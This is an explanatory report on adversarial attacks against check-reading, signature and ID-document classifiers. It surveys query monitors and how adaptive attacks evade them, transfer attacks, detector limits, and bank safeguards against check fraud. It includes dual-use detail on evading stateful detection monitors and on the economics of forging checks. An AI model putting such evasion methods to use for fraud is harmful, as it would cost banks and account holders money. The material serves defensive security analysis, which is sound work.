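Hiding a classifier's scores doesn't stop every attack. The Boundary Attack starts with an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class and gradually makes it more like the original, using only the predicted class at each step. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, ran it on small color photographs, where it always succeeded but took an average of 14,720 queries per image. The NES attack, which estimates the effect of small changes by averaging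 over many random variations of the image, took 325,200 queries without access to scores. Balkanski and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack on check software. It should be much harder to carry out on checks, because both readers must output the same wrong amount before the attacker sees any progress.

A system could also return rounded or randomly altered scores. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe this as an easy defense against attacks that use scores, but it may be harder than that. Fu, Luo and Guo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, report that attackers who adapt can get around even the leading defense that alters scores and can be added to an existing model, and they propose a replacement.

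Limiting queries looks more promising for a bank, because a person who deposits checks by phone has no legitimate reason to submit thousands of images. A high-confidence success took an average of 10,400 queries. At ten deposits a day, that many would take nearly three years, and each would be a real deposit that the bank could investigate.

However, both measures protect only the bank's own system. The licensed software displayed its scores, which a bank needs for its threshold, so anyone with a copy can run the whole search in private. A supplier could vet its customers and limit test licenses, but this fails if even one customer, employee or thief misuses a copy.

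### Watching for near-identical images

A bank that can't cap the number of queries can look for suspicious patterns in them. In the patent application, Balkanski and colleagues propose software that monitors the images sent to a check system and identifies sequences that may be part of an attack. They argue that it could stop an attack before the attacker finds an image that works. SCAR should be easy to detect this way, because any two images it tests in the same round differ by only two pixels. The application reports no test of the monitoring, but other researchers have tested similar systems on photographs.

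Chen and colleagues built the first such monitor. It uses a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists. It then compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones from the same account. If the new image is too close to them on average, the monitor reports an attack and the service cancels the account. The researchers set the limit so that 0.1 percent of ordinary training images would cause a false alarm.

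Both attacks still succeeded, but the monitor detected the Boundary Attack an average of 288 times per image and NES 6,377 times. That is about one detection every 51 queries for each attack, so the monitor caught the attacker almost as soon as it had 50 images to compare. An attacker would have needed a new account after each detection. Chen and colleagues then tried to disguise the queries by randomly rotating, shifting or brightening each image, but their versions of NES still caused at least a hundred detections on average.

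This defense depends on accounts being hard to obtain. According to *Blacklight* (2020), a persistent attacker with multiple accounts could get past it. Blacklight, the monitor described in that paper, instead keeps one record for all users. It cuts each image into many short segments, converts them into fingerprints and rejects any image that shares too many fingerprints with an earlier one. The paper reports that none of the attacks it tested succeeded.

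Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that the rejections themselves help an attacker. Each one reveals that two images were too similar. Their method uses the first queries to learn roughly how different the images have to be, and then makes the smallest changes that the monitor doesn't reject. It can be added to many existing attacks. The table shows what it did for a version of NES that uses scores, on 100 images of each type protected by Blacklight:

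| Images | Success without adapting | Success after adapting | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 0% | 100% | 7,719 |

All four monitors tested failed against at least one adapted attack that succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. The extra queries would cost an attacker an estimated $1 to $18 on commercial services. One attack needed an average of only two accounts to defeat the monitor by Chen and colleagues, which cancels accounts. However, that attack counted any wrong class as a success, and a check fraudster needs a specific one.

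Lee and colleagues then designed a monitor that also examines how the classifier's confidence changes over a series of similar images. The confidences follow a trend in an attack, because each image depends on the results of earlier ones, but they shouldn't in a harmless series such as stills from a security camera. The monitor detected nearly all attack queries, with an average false-positive rate of 0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. In a separate test, it flagged none of the 200 series of camera stills, while Blacklight with its standard settings flagged 196.

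Lee and colleagues also ran two attacks with the adaptive method from Feng and colleagues, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. These failures are weaker evidence of security than they seem, because in Lee and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82 and 98 percent. The newer test may have used a weaker version of the attacks, and it left out NES, which had done best against Blacklight.

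In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) examined several monitors whose designers had claimed complete success. Their attack replaces the border of each image while it searches for changes to the center, then restores the original border at the end. The changing borders made the queries look different from each other, so the monitors detected far fewer of them. Randomly cropping each image before classification reduced the attack's success rate by up to 26.5 percent. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) concludes that defenses that respond to queries are essential against attacks that use only the predicted class, but that attackers can adapt to these defenses, so the defenses have to adapt too.

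For checks, the border attack suggests that a monitor should compare the two amount fields across queries and not just the whole image, most of which has no effect on the reading. Queries may also be harder to disguise in black and white. The adaptive method makes images less similar by adding larger changes in shade, but a binary image has no intermediate shades. An attacker would have to flip more pixels in the amount itself, which could spoil the measurement the query was meant to make. Nobody appears to have tested this.

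False alarms could be a bigger problem for banks than they were in these experiments. A tenant may write nearly the same rent check every month, an employer may print hundreds of payroll checks from one template, and a customer whose first photograph fails will take several more of the same check. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that monitors that compare images only in pairs can mistake harmless similar images for an attack. A looser limit would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, designers usually settle this trade-off by trial and error. Unlike a general image service, a bank knows who its customers are, so it could investigate only when one person sends many similar images and there is some sign that the confidence is shifting.

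### Attacks prepared on another model

A monitor can't detect queries that an attacker sends to a different model. An image that fools one classifier often fools another that does the same job, even one trained on different data. Researchers call this *transfer*. An attacker can build or obtain a substitute model, search for a successful image there, and submit only that image to the real system. Chen and colleagues call such attacks "surprisingly effective", though not certain to work, and acknowledge that their monitor can't detect them.

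Someone with a copy of the bank's software is in an even better position, because the image doesn't have to transfer to a different model. The image should work if the bank uses the same version and settings and prepares its images the same way. But resizing the image or slightly moving the cut-off in the bank's app could undo a change of 27 pixels.

The agreement rule becomes useful again if the attacker has only a substitute. Suppose an altered field has a 30 percent chance of being read as the intended amount by the bank's reader. If the two fields transfer independently, both will succeed only 9 percent of the time, and most of the failures will produce two different amounts and a referral. The researchers could watch the licensed software and correct the result, but this attacker can't watch the bank's readers. Lee and colleagues note that a substitute also needs training data that closely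 resembles the target's. For checks, this would mean a large collection of handwritten amounts in both digits and words. Balkanski and colleagues don't report whether a check that fooled one supplier's software also fooled another's, so the rate of transfer between check readers is unknown.

Chen and colleagues recommend covering both kinds of attack by combining a monitor with a classifier trained on attacked images from other models. The patent application instead pairs the monitor with its classifier for spoofed checks, which developers would train on ordinary checks and on checks altered by attacks such as SCAR. Another model would then combine the classifier's score with the monitor's. Balkanski and colleagues expect the image classifier to do better than the monitor when a fraudster makes few queries, but they give no figures for its accuracy. The classifier could also miss alterations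 made by a method that wasn't in its training data.

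## Classifiers that decide whether an image is genuine

An authenticity classifier gives each image a score, and the firm that uses it chooses a threshold. The system treats an image as genuine if its score reaches the threshold and as fake if it doesn't. In a neural network with one raw score for each answer, only the gap between the two matters. With raw scores *z*_G for "genuine" and *z*_F for "fake", softmax reduces to

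confidence in "genuine" = 1 / (1 + exp(*z*_F − *z*_G))

A threshold of 0.5 accepts any image for which "genuine" has the higher raw score.

### Two kinds of error

The classifier's *fake acceptance rate* is the share of fakes that it accepts, and its *genuine rejection rate* is the share of genuine items that it rejects. Researchers who study identity cards call these the "attack presentation classification error rate" (APCER) and the "bona fide presentation classification error rate" (BPCER).

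Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. In this invented example, the scores of fakes and genuine items follow bell curves with averages of 0 and 3, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Fakes accepted | Genuine items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% |

The *equal error rate* is the value at which the two rates match, here 6.7 percent. It lets researchers compare classifiers without agreeing on a threshold, but few firms would choose the threshold that produces it. If a firm wanted to accept only 1 percent of fakes, this classifier would reject 25 percent of genuine items.

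### Signatures

A signature classifier has to decide whether a particular customer wrote a signature. Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) used a common two-part design in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*. A neural network called SigNet, trained on other people's signatures, turned each image into a list of numbers describing the handwriting. A small classifier for each customer then used those numbers to decide whether the signature was genuine. Each small classifier was trained on five of the customer's signatures and five from each of the other customers, with no forgeries.

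They tested the system on four collections of signatures, including skilled forgeries (deliberate imitations). With one threshold for all signers, the equal error rate ranged from 5.2 to 12.0 percent. A system with hand-designed features instead of SigNet did much worse, at 19.6 to 28.0 percent.

Hafemann and colleagues then altered the pixels of signatures that the system had classified correctly. The table shows how often the best of their four attack methods succeeded against SigNet.

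| What the attacker lacks | Genuine signature rejected | Skilled forgery accepted | Another person's signature accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| The signatures used to train the customer's classifier | 98% | 83% | 75% |
| Those signatures and SigNet itself | 64% | 2% | 0% |

Getting a genuine signature rejected was easier throughout than getting a forgery accepted, probably because many different changes can spoil a genuine signature's match with the customer's others, while a forger has to find changes that create a match. Someone who wants to disown a signature later or block another person's check therefore has an easier task than a forger.

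The last row is the most realistic case for a bank. At the equal-error threshold, the system accepted 5 to 12 percent of skilled forgeries with no altered pixels. An attacker without SigNet could alter pixels to get only about 2 percent of the rejected forgeries accepted, so practicing the signature would probably help a forger more. Knowing the system also mattered more than being able to query it. The two methods that used only the system's outputs got at most 3.5 percent of the skilled forgeries accepted, even when run directly against the real system.

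The researchers also tried cleaning the images after the attack by blanking every pixel fainter than a cut-off. For the strongest attack, this cut the share of skilled forgeries accepted from 100 percent to between 12 and 14 percent. But when they combined cleaning with a version of SigNet trained to resist attacks, the share was between 77 and 84 percent. The attacker had to make larger changes to fool this version, and larger changes survived the cleaning. Hafemann and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the cleaning can plan for it. The cleaned images kept shades of gray inside the strokes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attacks would work after full binarization.

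### Printed, displayed and altered identity documents

Banks and other firms often ask new customers to photograph a passport or driver's license. The simplest attacks are to photograph a printed copy or an image on a screen instead, and *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) still counts both among the most important. Both can leave regular patterns in the photo that a classifier can learn to detect. A screen's pixel grid interferes with the camera's to produce wavy *moiré* patterns, and many printers build up shades from tiny dots.

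Most such traces are faint variations in shade or color, so the classifier needs the original photograph. The bank that takes a check deposit can examine the color picture from the customer's phone, but the paying bank usually receives only a black-and-white version, which lacks most of this evidence.

Two recent competitions measured how well such classifiers work on identity cards. The first, in 2024, had eight entries from five teams. The second drew 20 teams and 74 models, according to *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2025). One track gave teams a shared set of training images in order to compare algorithms, and another compared training data. The organizers measured the share of genuine cards each entry rejected at several fixed rates of accepting fakes, then ranked entries by a weighted average of those shares, lowest first, as Biometric Update's *ID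 card PAD competition at IJCB 2025* explains.

| Best entry | Equal error rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21.87% | 74.30% |
| 2025, algorithm track | 11.44% | 40.48% |
| 2025, data track | 6.36% | 14.76% |

The 2024 winner made errors on about a fifth of images at its equal-error threshold, but at the fixed settings used for the ranking score it rejected, on average, about three quarters of genuine cards. Results had improved greatly by 2025. The organizers link the remaining difficulty to the limited number of training images, especially of genuine cards, which are hard to collect because of privacy law and rules against copying official documents.

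Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *FantasyID*, avoided this problem by inventing their own cards. They designed 13 templates in ten languages, put real people's faces on them, printed 362 plastic cards and captured each with two phones and an office scanner. They then digitally swapped faces or replaced text such as names and dates. This imitates an attacker who sends an altered file in place of a camera picture.

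Researchers tested four published detectors without retraining them. For each detector, they chose the threshold that accepted 10 percent of the fakes in a validation set, then applied it to a test set that included new card designs and faces.

| Detector | Genuine cards rejected | All altered cards accepted | Cards with a swapped face accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 47.7% | 4.0% | 28.0% |
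| TruFor | 62.0% | 4.9% | 34.7% |
| FatFormer | 92.3% | 6.5% | 24.0% |
| UniFD | 92.7% | 8.3% | 7.3% |

The low acceptance rates for altered cards are misleading by themselves. UniFD accepted 8.3 percent of the altered cards but only 7.3 percent of the genuine ones, so it was no better than guessing. FatFormer was nearly as bad. Both look for images that are entirely computer-generated, and both shrink the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which blurs the traces of alteration around small pieces of text.

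TruFor and MMFusion, which look for edited regions, were very good at telling genuine cards from cards with altered text. Given a random card of each kind, TruFor would score the genuine one higher more than 99 percent of the time. It still rejected 62 percent of genuine cards, because the threshold that suited the validation set was far too strict for the new card designs. A better threshold existed, but engineers would have needed genuine examples of those designs to find it. A bank could have the same problem whenever a printer introduces a new style of check.

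When faces were swapped, TruFor ranked the genuine card above the altered one only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so no threshold would have helped much. Korshunov and colleagues attribute this to the face-swapping software, which blurred the edge of the new face into its surroundings, while the new text had sharper joins. An attacker who blended text as carefully might do better than these results suggest.

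### Documents from unfamiliar generators

Image generators can now produce a whole document without starting from a genuine one. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of 53 publications on identity-document forgery, describes a service called OnlyFake that sold pictures of fake passports and licenses for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000.

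A detector that looks for moiré patterns or printer dots will find neither in a generated picture that an attacker uploads directly, because the picture was never printed or photographed from a screen. Detectors of edited regions have a similar difficulty, because a picture generated in one piece may have no boundary between original and altered material.

A detector can learn the traces that particular generators leave, but a new generator may not leave the same ones. The survey tested publicly available models on synthetic identity cards that were not in their training data. Even the strongest model accepted more than 25 percent of the fakes at settings meant to favor security. This test is harder and more realistic than one in which the training and test fakes come from the same software.

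Das and colleagues recommend relying less on physical traces and more on whether a document is internally consistent and matches the official template. An identity card has a fixed layout, and its dates, numbers and names must agree with each other. The survey also found that current generators often garble non-Latin scripts when they replace text, which detectors can look for, at least until generators improve.

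A detector has less to compare on a check. Check designs vary widely, and the main information that appears twice is the amount, in digits and in words, which a generator can easily make agree. A forger who copies the account details from a real check can produce an image with no internal contradiction. To detect the forgery, the bank would have to compare the image with the customer's earlier checks or list of checks issued.

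### Looking for altered pixels on a check

A misreading attack may alter only a few pixels in the amount on an otherwise genuine check. In their patent application, Balkanski and colleagues place a classifier for spoofed checks between the two amount readers and final approval. It examines a check once the readers agree on an amount, and it requires no changes to the readers.

The classifier can be one or more convolutional networks, trained on ordinary checks and on spoofed ones that a developer makes in bulk with SCAR. People who review suspicious checks can supply more examples. No error rates have been published for this classifier, so it cannot be compared with the systems above.

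Producing 10,000 spoofed checks to train the classifier would take 600 million queries, at the earlier rough estimate of 60,000 for each successful check. A developer could avoid many of these queries by also training on images that fool only one reader, which should be easier to make. Spoofed checks are also hard to detect, because a successful attack may alter only about 27 pixels, all on the edges of strokes, where genuine scans are rough too.

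Esipov (2024), in *An approach to detecting L0-optimized attacks on image processing neural networks*, tried to find altered pixels without training a detector on attacks. The method measures how much each pixel differs from the average of its neighbors and how unusual its value is in the image as a whole, then multiplies the two numbers to get an anomaly score. If any pixel's score exceeds a threshold, the method flags the image.

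Esipov tested it on an attack that changes one pixel and on another, JSMA, that changes a small percentage of them. These were the accuracies at the best threshold for each attack:

| Images | One-pixel attack | JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Small color photographs | 94.3% | 98.1–98.3% |
| The same collection in gray | 88.7% | 94.1–94.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 80.1% | 62.3–67.2% |

The method did worst on the handwritten digits, which are the closest to check images because they are almost black and white. If half the test images were altered, as seems likely, then in the weakest digit result the method caught 87 percent of the altered digits but also flagged 63 percent of the clean ones. The best threshold also differed from attack to attack, and a bank wouldn't know in advance which attack to expect.

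Counting differing neighbors suggests that the method would do even worse against SCAR. In a pure black-and-white image all black pixels have the same value, so the method must rely mostly on comparing each pixel with its neighbors. A black speck on blank paper differs from all eight of its neighbors. If SCAR makes a straight vertical stroke one pixel wider at one point, the new pixel differs from five of its neighbors, as does the corner pixel of any square-ended stroke. The method could probably catch scattered specks, but it couldn't tell SCAR's changes from ordinary handwriting.

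Another method in Esipov's comparison may suit checks better. It runs several models on the same image and treats disagreement as a sign of attack, because a change designed for one model may not fool another. Its developers reported 97 percent accuracy at detecting JSMA on handwritten digits. A bank could try this by running two differently trained readers on the same digits, though this would require more computing and lead to more referrals.

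### A detector is another classifier

It is tempting to think that a good detector would make it unnecessary to fix the classifier it protects. Farivar, Walters and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting fraud in image recognition systems*, a Capital One patent, add a second network to a face recognizer in this way. For a check, let *D*(**x**) be the detector's score for how genuine the image looks and *τ* its threshold. The system then accepts an amount *y* when

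*F*_C(**x**)_*y* ≥ *t*, *F*_L(**x**)_*y* ≥ *t* and *D*(**x**) ≥ *τ*

The attacker must now meet three conditions instead of two. With access to all three scores, they could run a search like SCAR that favors pixel flips that raise the confidence in the target amount without lowering *D*. This search would take more flips and queries and fail more often, but it could still succeed. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples.

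Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues, in *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier*, measured how much extra classifiers help. A *one-class classifier* learns what a single group looks like and rejects everything else, whereas a two-class classifier has to label every image "genuine" or "fake". The "one-and-a-half-class" design combines a two-class classifier with a one-class classifier for genuine images and another for fakes. A final classifier decides from their three scores. The detector in the patent application learns from examples of known attacks, but the one-class parts of this design need no such examples, so in principle they can also reject images produced by a new attack.

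The test was to detect whether someone had enlarged a grayscale photograph. The combined design was right 99.9 percent of the time without an attack. The researchers, who had full knowledge of the design, altered 100 fakes, and all of them fooled it. The average change (root mean square) was 0.22 gray levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255.

The design failed partly because of how it combined the scores. In 81 of the 100 cases, the one-class classifier for genuine images correctly rejected the altered image, but the final classifier accepted it. The researchers replaced the final classifier with a simpler rule that accepts an image only if all three scores pass. The table shows the average change an attacker needed to fool each version. The stricter settings require an image to score as high as the best-scoring genuine images.

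| Genuine images rejected | Two-class classifier alone | Original combination | All three must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.264 |
| 1% | 0.282 | 0.236 | 0.280 |
| 50% | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.343 |
| 90% | 0.355 | 0.329 | 0.476 |

At every setting, the new rule forced the attacker to make larger changes than the original combination did, but the attack still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. The rule's advantage over the two-class classifier alone was less consistent. The rule was clearly harder to fool at the default setting, but the two were about equally hard to fool when each rejected 1 percent of genuine images, and the rule was only slightly harder to fool when each rejected 50 percent. Its advantage became large again only at settings that rejected most genuine images, which no bank would tolerate. The rule did better in a separate test on blurred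 images.

A modern neural network made no errors on the same task without an attack, but a change of only 0.041 was enough to fool it. High accuracy on ordinary fakes is therefore poor evidence that a detector can resist an attack.

These distortions are far too faint to survive binarization, so the figures don't apply to black-and-white checks, but the flaw in combining scores could still affect them. If the model that merges the patent application's two scores, from the image detector and the query monitor, learns to give the image detector's score little weight, it could approve a check that the detector had flagged. Lorch and colleagues show that developers should test the combined decision under attack, as well as each part.

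### When fakes are rare

Even when nobody attacks the detector itself, most of its alarms can be false if spoofs are rare. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are spoofs, and the detector misses 10 percent of the spoofs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine images. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the true share of spoofed checks.) The detector catches 90 spoofs, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine images. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

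In general, if a share *π* of images are spoofs, the detector catches a share *h* of them, and it flags a share *f* of genuine images, then

share of alarms that are right = *πh* / (*πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When *π* is very small, the result depends mostly on *f*. Catching all 100 spoofs instead of 90 would barely change the share of alarms that are right, but cutting the false alarms would change it a lot:

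| Genuine images flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% |

Overall accuracy is useless here because a program that called every image genuine would be right 99.99 percent of the time, while the detector in the first row is right about 99.0 percent. Published equal error rates are also far too high for a bank. A detector with an equal error rate of 6.36 percent, the best in the 2025 identity-card competition, would flag about 63,600 genuine images while catching 94 spoofs.

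At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, automatically rejecting every flagged check would turn away 9,999 honest deposits. Balkanski and colleagues describe rejecting altered checks in one part of the application, but elsewhere they describe software that only alerts the system to review the image. Review is more sensible when most of the detector's alarms are false.

### What a detector adds

Even a detector whose alarms are mostly false greatly narrows the search. In the example, one in every 10,000 images is a spoof, but among flagged images it is one in 112. If each review takes a minute, catching a spoof takes just under two hours of staff time. That might not be worthwhile to stop someone from turning $401 into $701, but it would be for a spoof that added thousands of dollars. The bank could therefore flag large amounts more readily than small ones.

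A reviewer can catch a misreading attack without finding the altered pixels, because the true amount is still legible. Forged alterations and generated checks may fool the reviewer as well as the classifier, so the bank may have to call the customer.

A detector given the color photograph might also catch a washed check from traces of the old ink or an unfamiliar signature. Classifiers that read the amount can't detect this kind of fraud.

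Secrecy may be a detector's most valuable protection. In the signature experiments, the success rate of the best attack on skilled forgeries fell from 100 percent to about 2 percent when the attacker had neither SigNet nor the customers' training signatures. An attacker with a licensed copy of check software can practice on its amount readers in private, but not on a detector that the bank trained on its own checks and never released. The bank would also have to keep the detector's scores secret and retrain the detector if a copy leaked.

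## How an accepted image becomes a loss

A fraudster who gets a false amount past the classifiers earns nothing until someone withdraws the money. Before that, the check usually has to get past two banks. The *bank of deposit* receives the image and credits the fraudster's account, and the *paying bank* takes the money from the customer who wrote the check. Suppose the fraudster wants $701 for the $401 check. The table shows what must happen at each step for the fraud to succeed, and the main safeguard against it.

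| Step | What the fraudster needs | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The false image reaches the bank as an ordinary photograph | Secure capture |
| 2 | The software accepts $701 | The two amount readers and the amount the depositor types |
| 3 | Nobody at the bank of deposit notices | Human review |
| 4 | The paying bank pays $701 | Comparison with the issuer's own record |
| 5 | Someone withdraws the money before anyone objects | Deposit limits and holds |

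Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the chances of getting through each step after passing the earlier ones. Then

P(loss) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

If each step had a 60 percent chance of success (an invented figure) and the steps were independent, the fraudster would succeed about 8 percent of the time. But success at the second step makes the third much easier, because the bank may never show a reviewer a check that the software reads as $701 with high confidence.

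### The safeguards

Secure capture means ensuring that the image the bank receives is the one the camera took. *Digital Check Forgery Attacks on Client Check Truncation Systems* (Gjomemo, Malik and colleagues, 2014) suggests that tamper-resistant hardware in the phone should sign the image before other software can change it, so that the bank could detect a substituted file. Signing wouldn't help if someone altered the paper check before photographing it.

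The depositor usually types the amount into the app, and the bank can compare it with the software's reading. This catches typing errors and accidental misreadings, but a fraudster will type $701 to match the false reading. The false reading then looks better supported, because three figures agree instead of two.

Human reviewers see only some of the checks. The Federal Reserve's *Types of Fraudulent Checks* lists signs of alteration they can look for, such as erasure marks, uneven color, mismatched type and inconsistent handwriting. Many of these signs are harder to see in the black-and-white image the paying bank usually receives. Scans also make it hard to spot erasable ink or a copied and printed signature, according to *Detecting Fraudulent Bank Checks*, a research chapter on automated ways to find both.

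Software can help banks choose which checks to send to a reviewer. The Federal Reserve's *In-Clearing Check Fraud Prevention* describes programs for paying banks that flag unusual serial numbers, payees and amounts, and that estimate whether an image shows a forgery. These programs are probably better at catching large frauds than small ones, since a payment of $701 wouldn't stand out in an account that often pays $401.

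*Positive pay* is the safeguard that depends least on the image. A business sends its bank a list of the checks it has issued, and the bank compares each incoming check with the list. If the list shows $401 and the check arrives as $701, the bank can stop the payment however convincing the image looks. But Gjomemo and colleagues cite a survey of 5,700 companies, now more than a decade old, in which 23 percent didn't use the service because of its cost. The service is also mainly for businesses, so consumers have to compare their own records with their statements, and many don't.

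Deposit limits cap what a fraudster can gain from one account, and holds give other people time to object. According to Gjomemo and colleagues, banks seemed to apply the limits to individuals but not to business customers. A paying bank generally has to refuse a check by midnight on the banking day after it receives it, so a customer who reads a statement at the end of the month will be too late for the bank to refuse the check. Insiders can also bypass holds. American Banker's *Truist insider and postal worker sentenced in fraud ring* describes a Truist insider who let a fraud ring withdraw deposits early.

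### Three altered checks at three banks

Gjomemo and colleagues also tested whether real banks would pay on altered images. They took three checks for small amounts and changed the amount on each, in both digits and words, by rearranging characters from the same check. They then replaced the camera's picture on an Android phone with each altered image and deposited it through the app of a different Fortune 500 bank. The payer and payee were the same person, so no customer lost money.

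All three checks that Gjomemo and colleagues altered cleared within a business day. The alterations changed an average of 0.43 percent of the pixels, or about 8,300 in a 1,600 by 1,200 picture. That is roughly 60 times the share that Balkanski and colleagues changed in their successful high-confidence attacks, because Gjomemo and colleagues wanted a person to read the new amount too. The banks' amount readers presumably worked correctly.

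Earlier tests with unaltered checks gave some idea of how the banks processed deposits. When the researchers typed an amount that differed from the one on the check, the bank asked them to enter it again. If they repeated the wrong amount, the bank accepted it temporarily but eventually credited the amount written on the check. The researchers took this correction as a sign that a person had stepped in. When they misspelled names on a check, the deposit went through, which suggested that the software wasn't reading the names.

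A fraudster who can withdraw the temporary credit before the bank corrects the amount may not need to deceive the software, because typing $701 for a $401 check could have the same effect. The misreading attack is useful mainly because it removes the mismatch between the typed amount and the software's reading, which would otherwise lead to a correction.

Three successes in three attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 37 percent. The researchers called their experiments "light-weight" and didn't try forged account numbers, checks made from scratch or large amounts, which banks may examine more carefully than small ones. They told the banks almost five months before submitting the paper, and the banks acknowledged the problem and began working on countermeasures. The phone ran a version of Android from 2012, so the result can't show how today's apps would respond.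 In 2020, though, some of the same researchers still considered remote deposit vulnerable to digital forgery and many other attacks (Malik, Gjomemo and colleagues, *Remote Check Truncation Systems*).

### Printing and photographing a few pixels

The images in this experiment were never printed or photographed after they were altered. If secure capture prevented file substitution, a fraudster would have to print the altered check and photograph it. A misreading attack that depends on about 27 pixels might not survive that process, though a visible change from $401 to $701 easily would.

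Printing an altered pixel is easier than capturing it with a camera. A personal check is about six inches wide, so in an image 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers about 0.15 millimeters of paper. An ordinary office printer can produce a mark that small. But the camera's pixels almost never line up with the printed ones, so a printed pixel usually falls across two or four pixels of the photograph. Binarization keeps the mark only if the ink covers enough of at least one of them.

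Suppose a pixel turns black when ink covers at least half of it. By a rough calculation, a one-pixel bump on the edge of a straight stroke survives a random shift of the grid about 81 percent of the time. If 27 changed pixels each had that chance independently, all of them would survive only about 3 times in 1,000. The attack might still work with some of them missing, but blur, spreading ink and uneven light would make it less likely to. The new photograph would also change the edges of all the other strokes on the check, and the attacker chose the 27 pixels to work with the old edges.

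An attacker could make the marks larger or search for changes that work across many simulated photographs. Anish Athalye and colleagues used the second approach in 2017 to make a plastic turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle from most angles. They had full access to the classifier and could use color. For an attacker who can only submit images, testing each change on 20 simulated photographs would raise the earlier rough estimate of 60,000 queries per successful check to 1.2 million.

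Nobody seems to have published a test of whether attacks that make check software misread an image still work after the image is printed and photographed. The nearest evidence is that Song and Shmatikov had difficulty getting Tesseract to misread altered words once they were printed.

Substituting an image file avoids the printer and the lens, but the bank's app may still process the image. One of the apps that Gjomemo and colleagues examined compressed a picture from about 700 kilobytes to 80 and reduced its height from 1,200 to 1,125 pixels. They point out that the lost detail makes forgeries harder to detect. Losing that detail could also undo an attack meant to make the classifier misread the check.

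### Which fraud would a rational criminal choose?

A fraudster who wants more than $401 can make the software misread the check, change the amount written on it, or fabricate a check. The safeguards work differently in each case.

| | Misread amount | Digitally altered amount | Fabricated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer sees | $401 | $701 | Whatever the forger wrote |
| The amount readers are | Wrong | Right | Right |
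| The fraudster needs | Check software to practice on and thousands of queries | A check and image-editing skill | Account details and a way to produce a check |
| The possible gain is | The gap between two amounts that look alike | Any increase | Any amount the account can cover |
| Positive pay | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it unless the forger copies a listed number and amount |

Human review stops a misreading attack outright, but a good forgery may get past the reviewer. This is the clearest difference between the misreading attack and the other two.

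The misreading attack also pays poorly. The largest gain among the published examples is $300. Even at a hypothetical one cent per query, 60,000 queries would cost $600, twice that gain. A private copy of the software would make the queries nearly free, but the fraudster would first have to get one. Larger checks would improve the return. Changing a 4 to a 7 on a check for $40,100 adds $30,000, but a bank is more likely to have a person look at a check of that size.

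A thief who washes a check keeps the genuine signature and can enter a new payee and any amount, and the deposit often looks routine. *Washed Away*, an article published by Louisiana State University's law review, describes how thieves turn modest payments into checks for thousands of dollars, made out to themselves or to a recruited "money mule".

A fabricated supporting document can make it unnecessary to alter the check. The IRS's *Eight individuals plead to roles in $11 million bank fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes people who impersonated the payees of stolen checks, often with business documents in the payees' names. They deposited or tried to deposit more than 100 checks worth over $11 million. When a thief poses as the payee of an unaltered check, the classifiers read the amount correctly, and the check's number, amount and payee all match the issuer's list. Only verifying the identity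 of the person opening the account could stop the fraud, which is why classifiers that judge identity documents matter here.

An attacker's best reason to use a misreading attack is deniability. The depositor has a genuine check for $401, the image still shows $401 to anyone who looks, and the false reading of $701 resembles an ordinary software error. If caught once, the depositor could plausibly claim to know nothing about it. That excuse is weaker if the depositor typed $701 into the app, and it would stop working after a few deposits. Fraudsters who use other people's accounts have less need for it, since the bank will question the account holder first.

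A rational fraudster would therefore usually alter or fabricate a check. That could change if banks became much better at detecting visible forgeries without changing their amount readers, or if someone sold a tool that made misreading attacks cheap. Misreading attacks may also be more attractive for documents that nobody compares with another record, such as receipts in an expense system that pays small claims automatically.

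### What check fraudsters do

Banks report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Between February 27 and August 31, 2023, FinCEN received 15,417 reports of check fraud linked to mail theft, covering more than $688 million. The thieves most often altered the stolen checks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN analysis finds mail theft-related check fraud a widespread problem for banks* (2024). The median report was for $14,215, about 47 times the $300 gain from the misread check.

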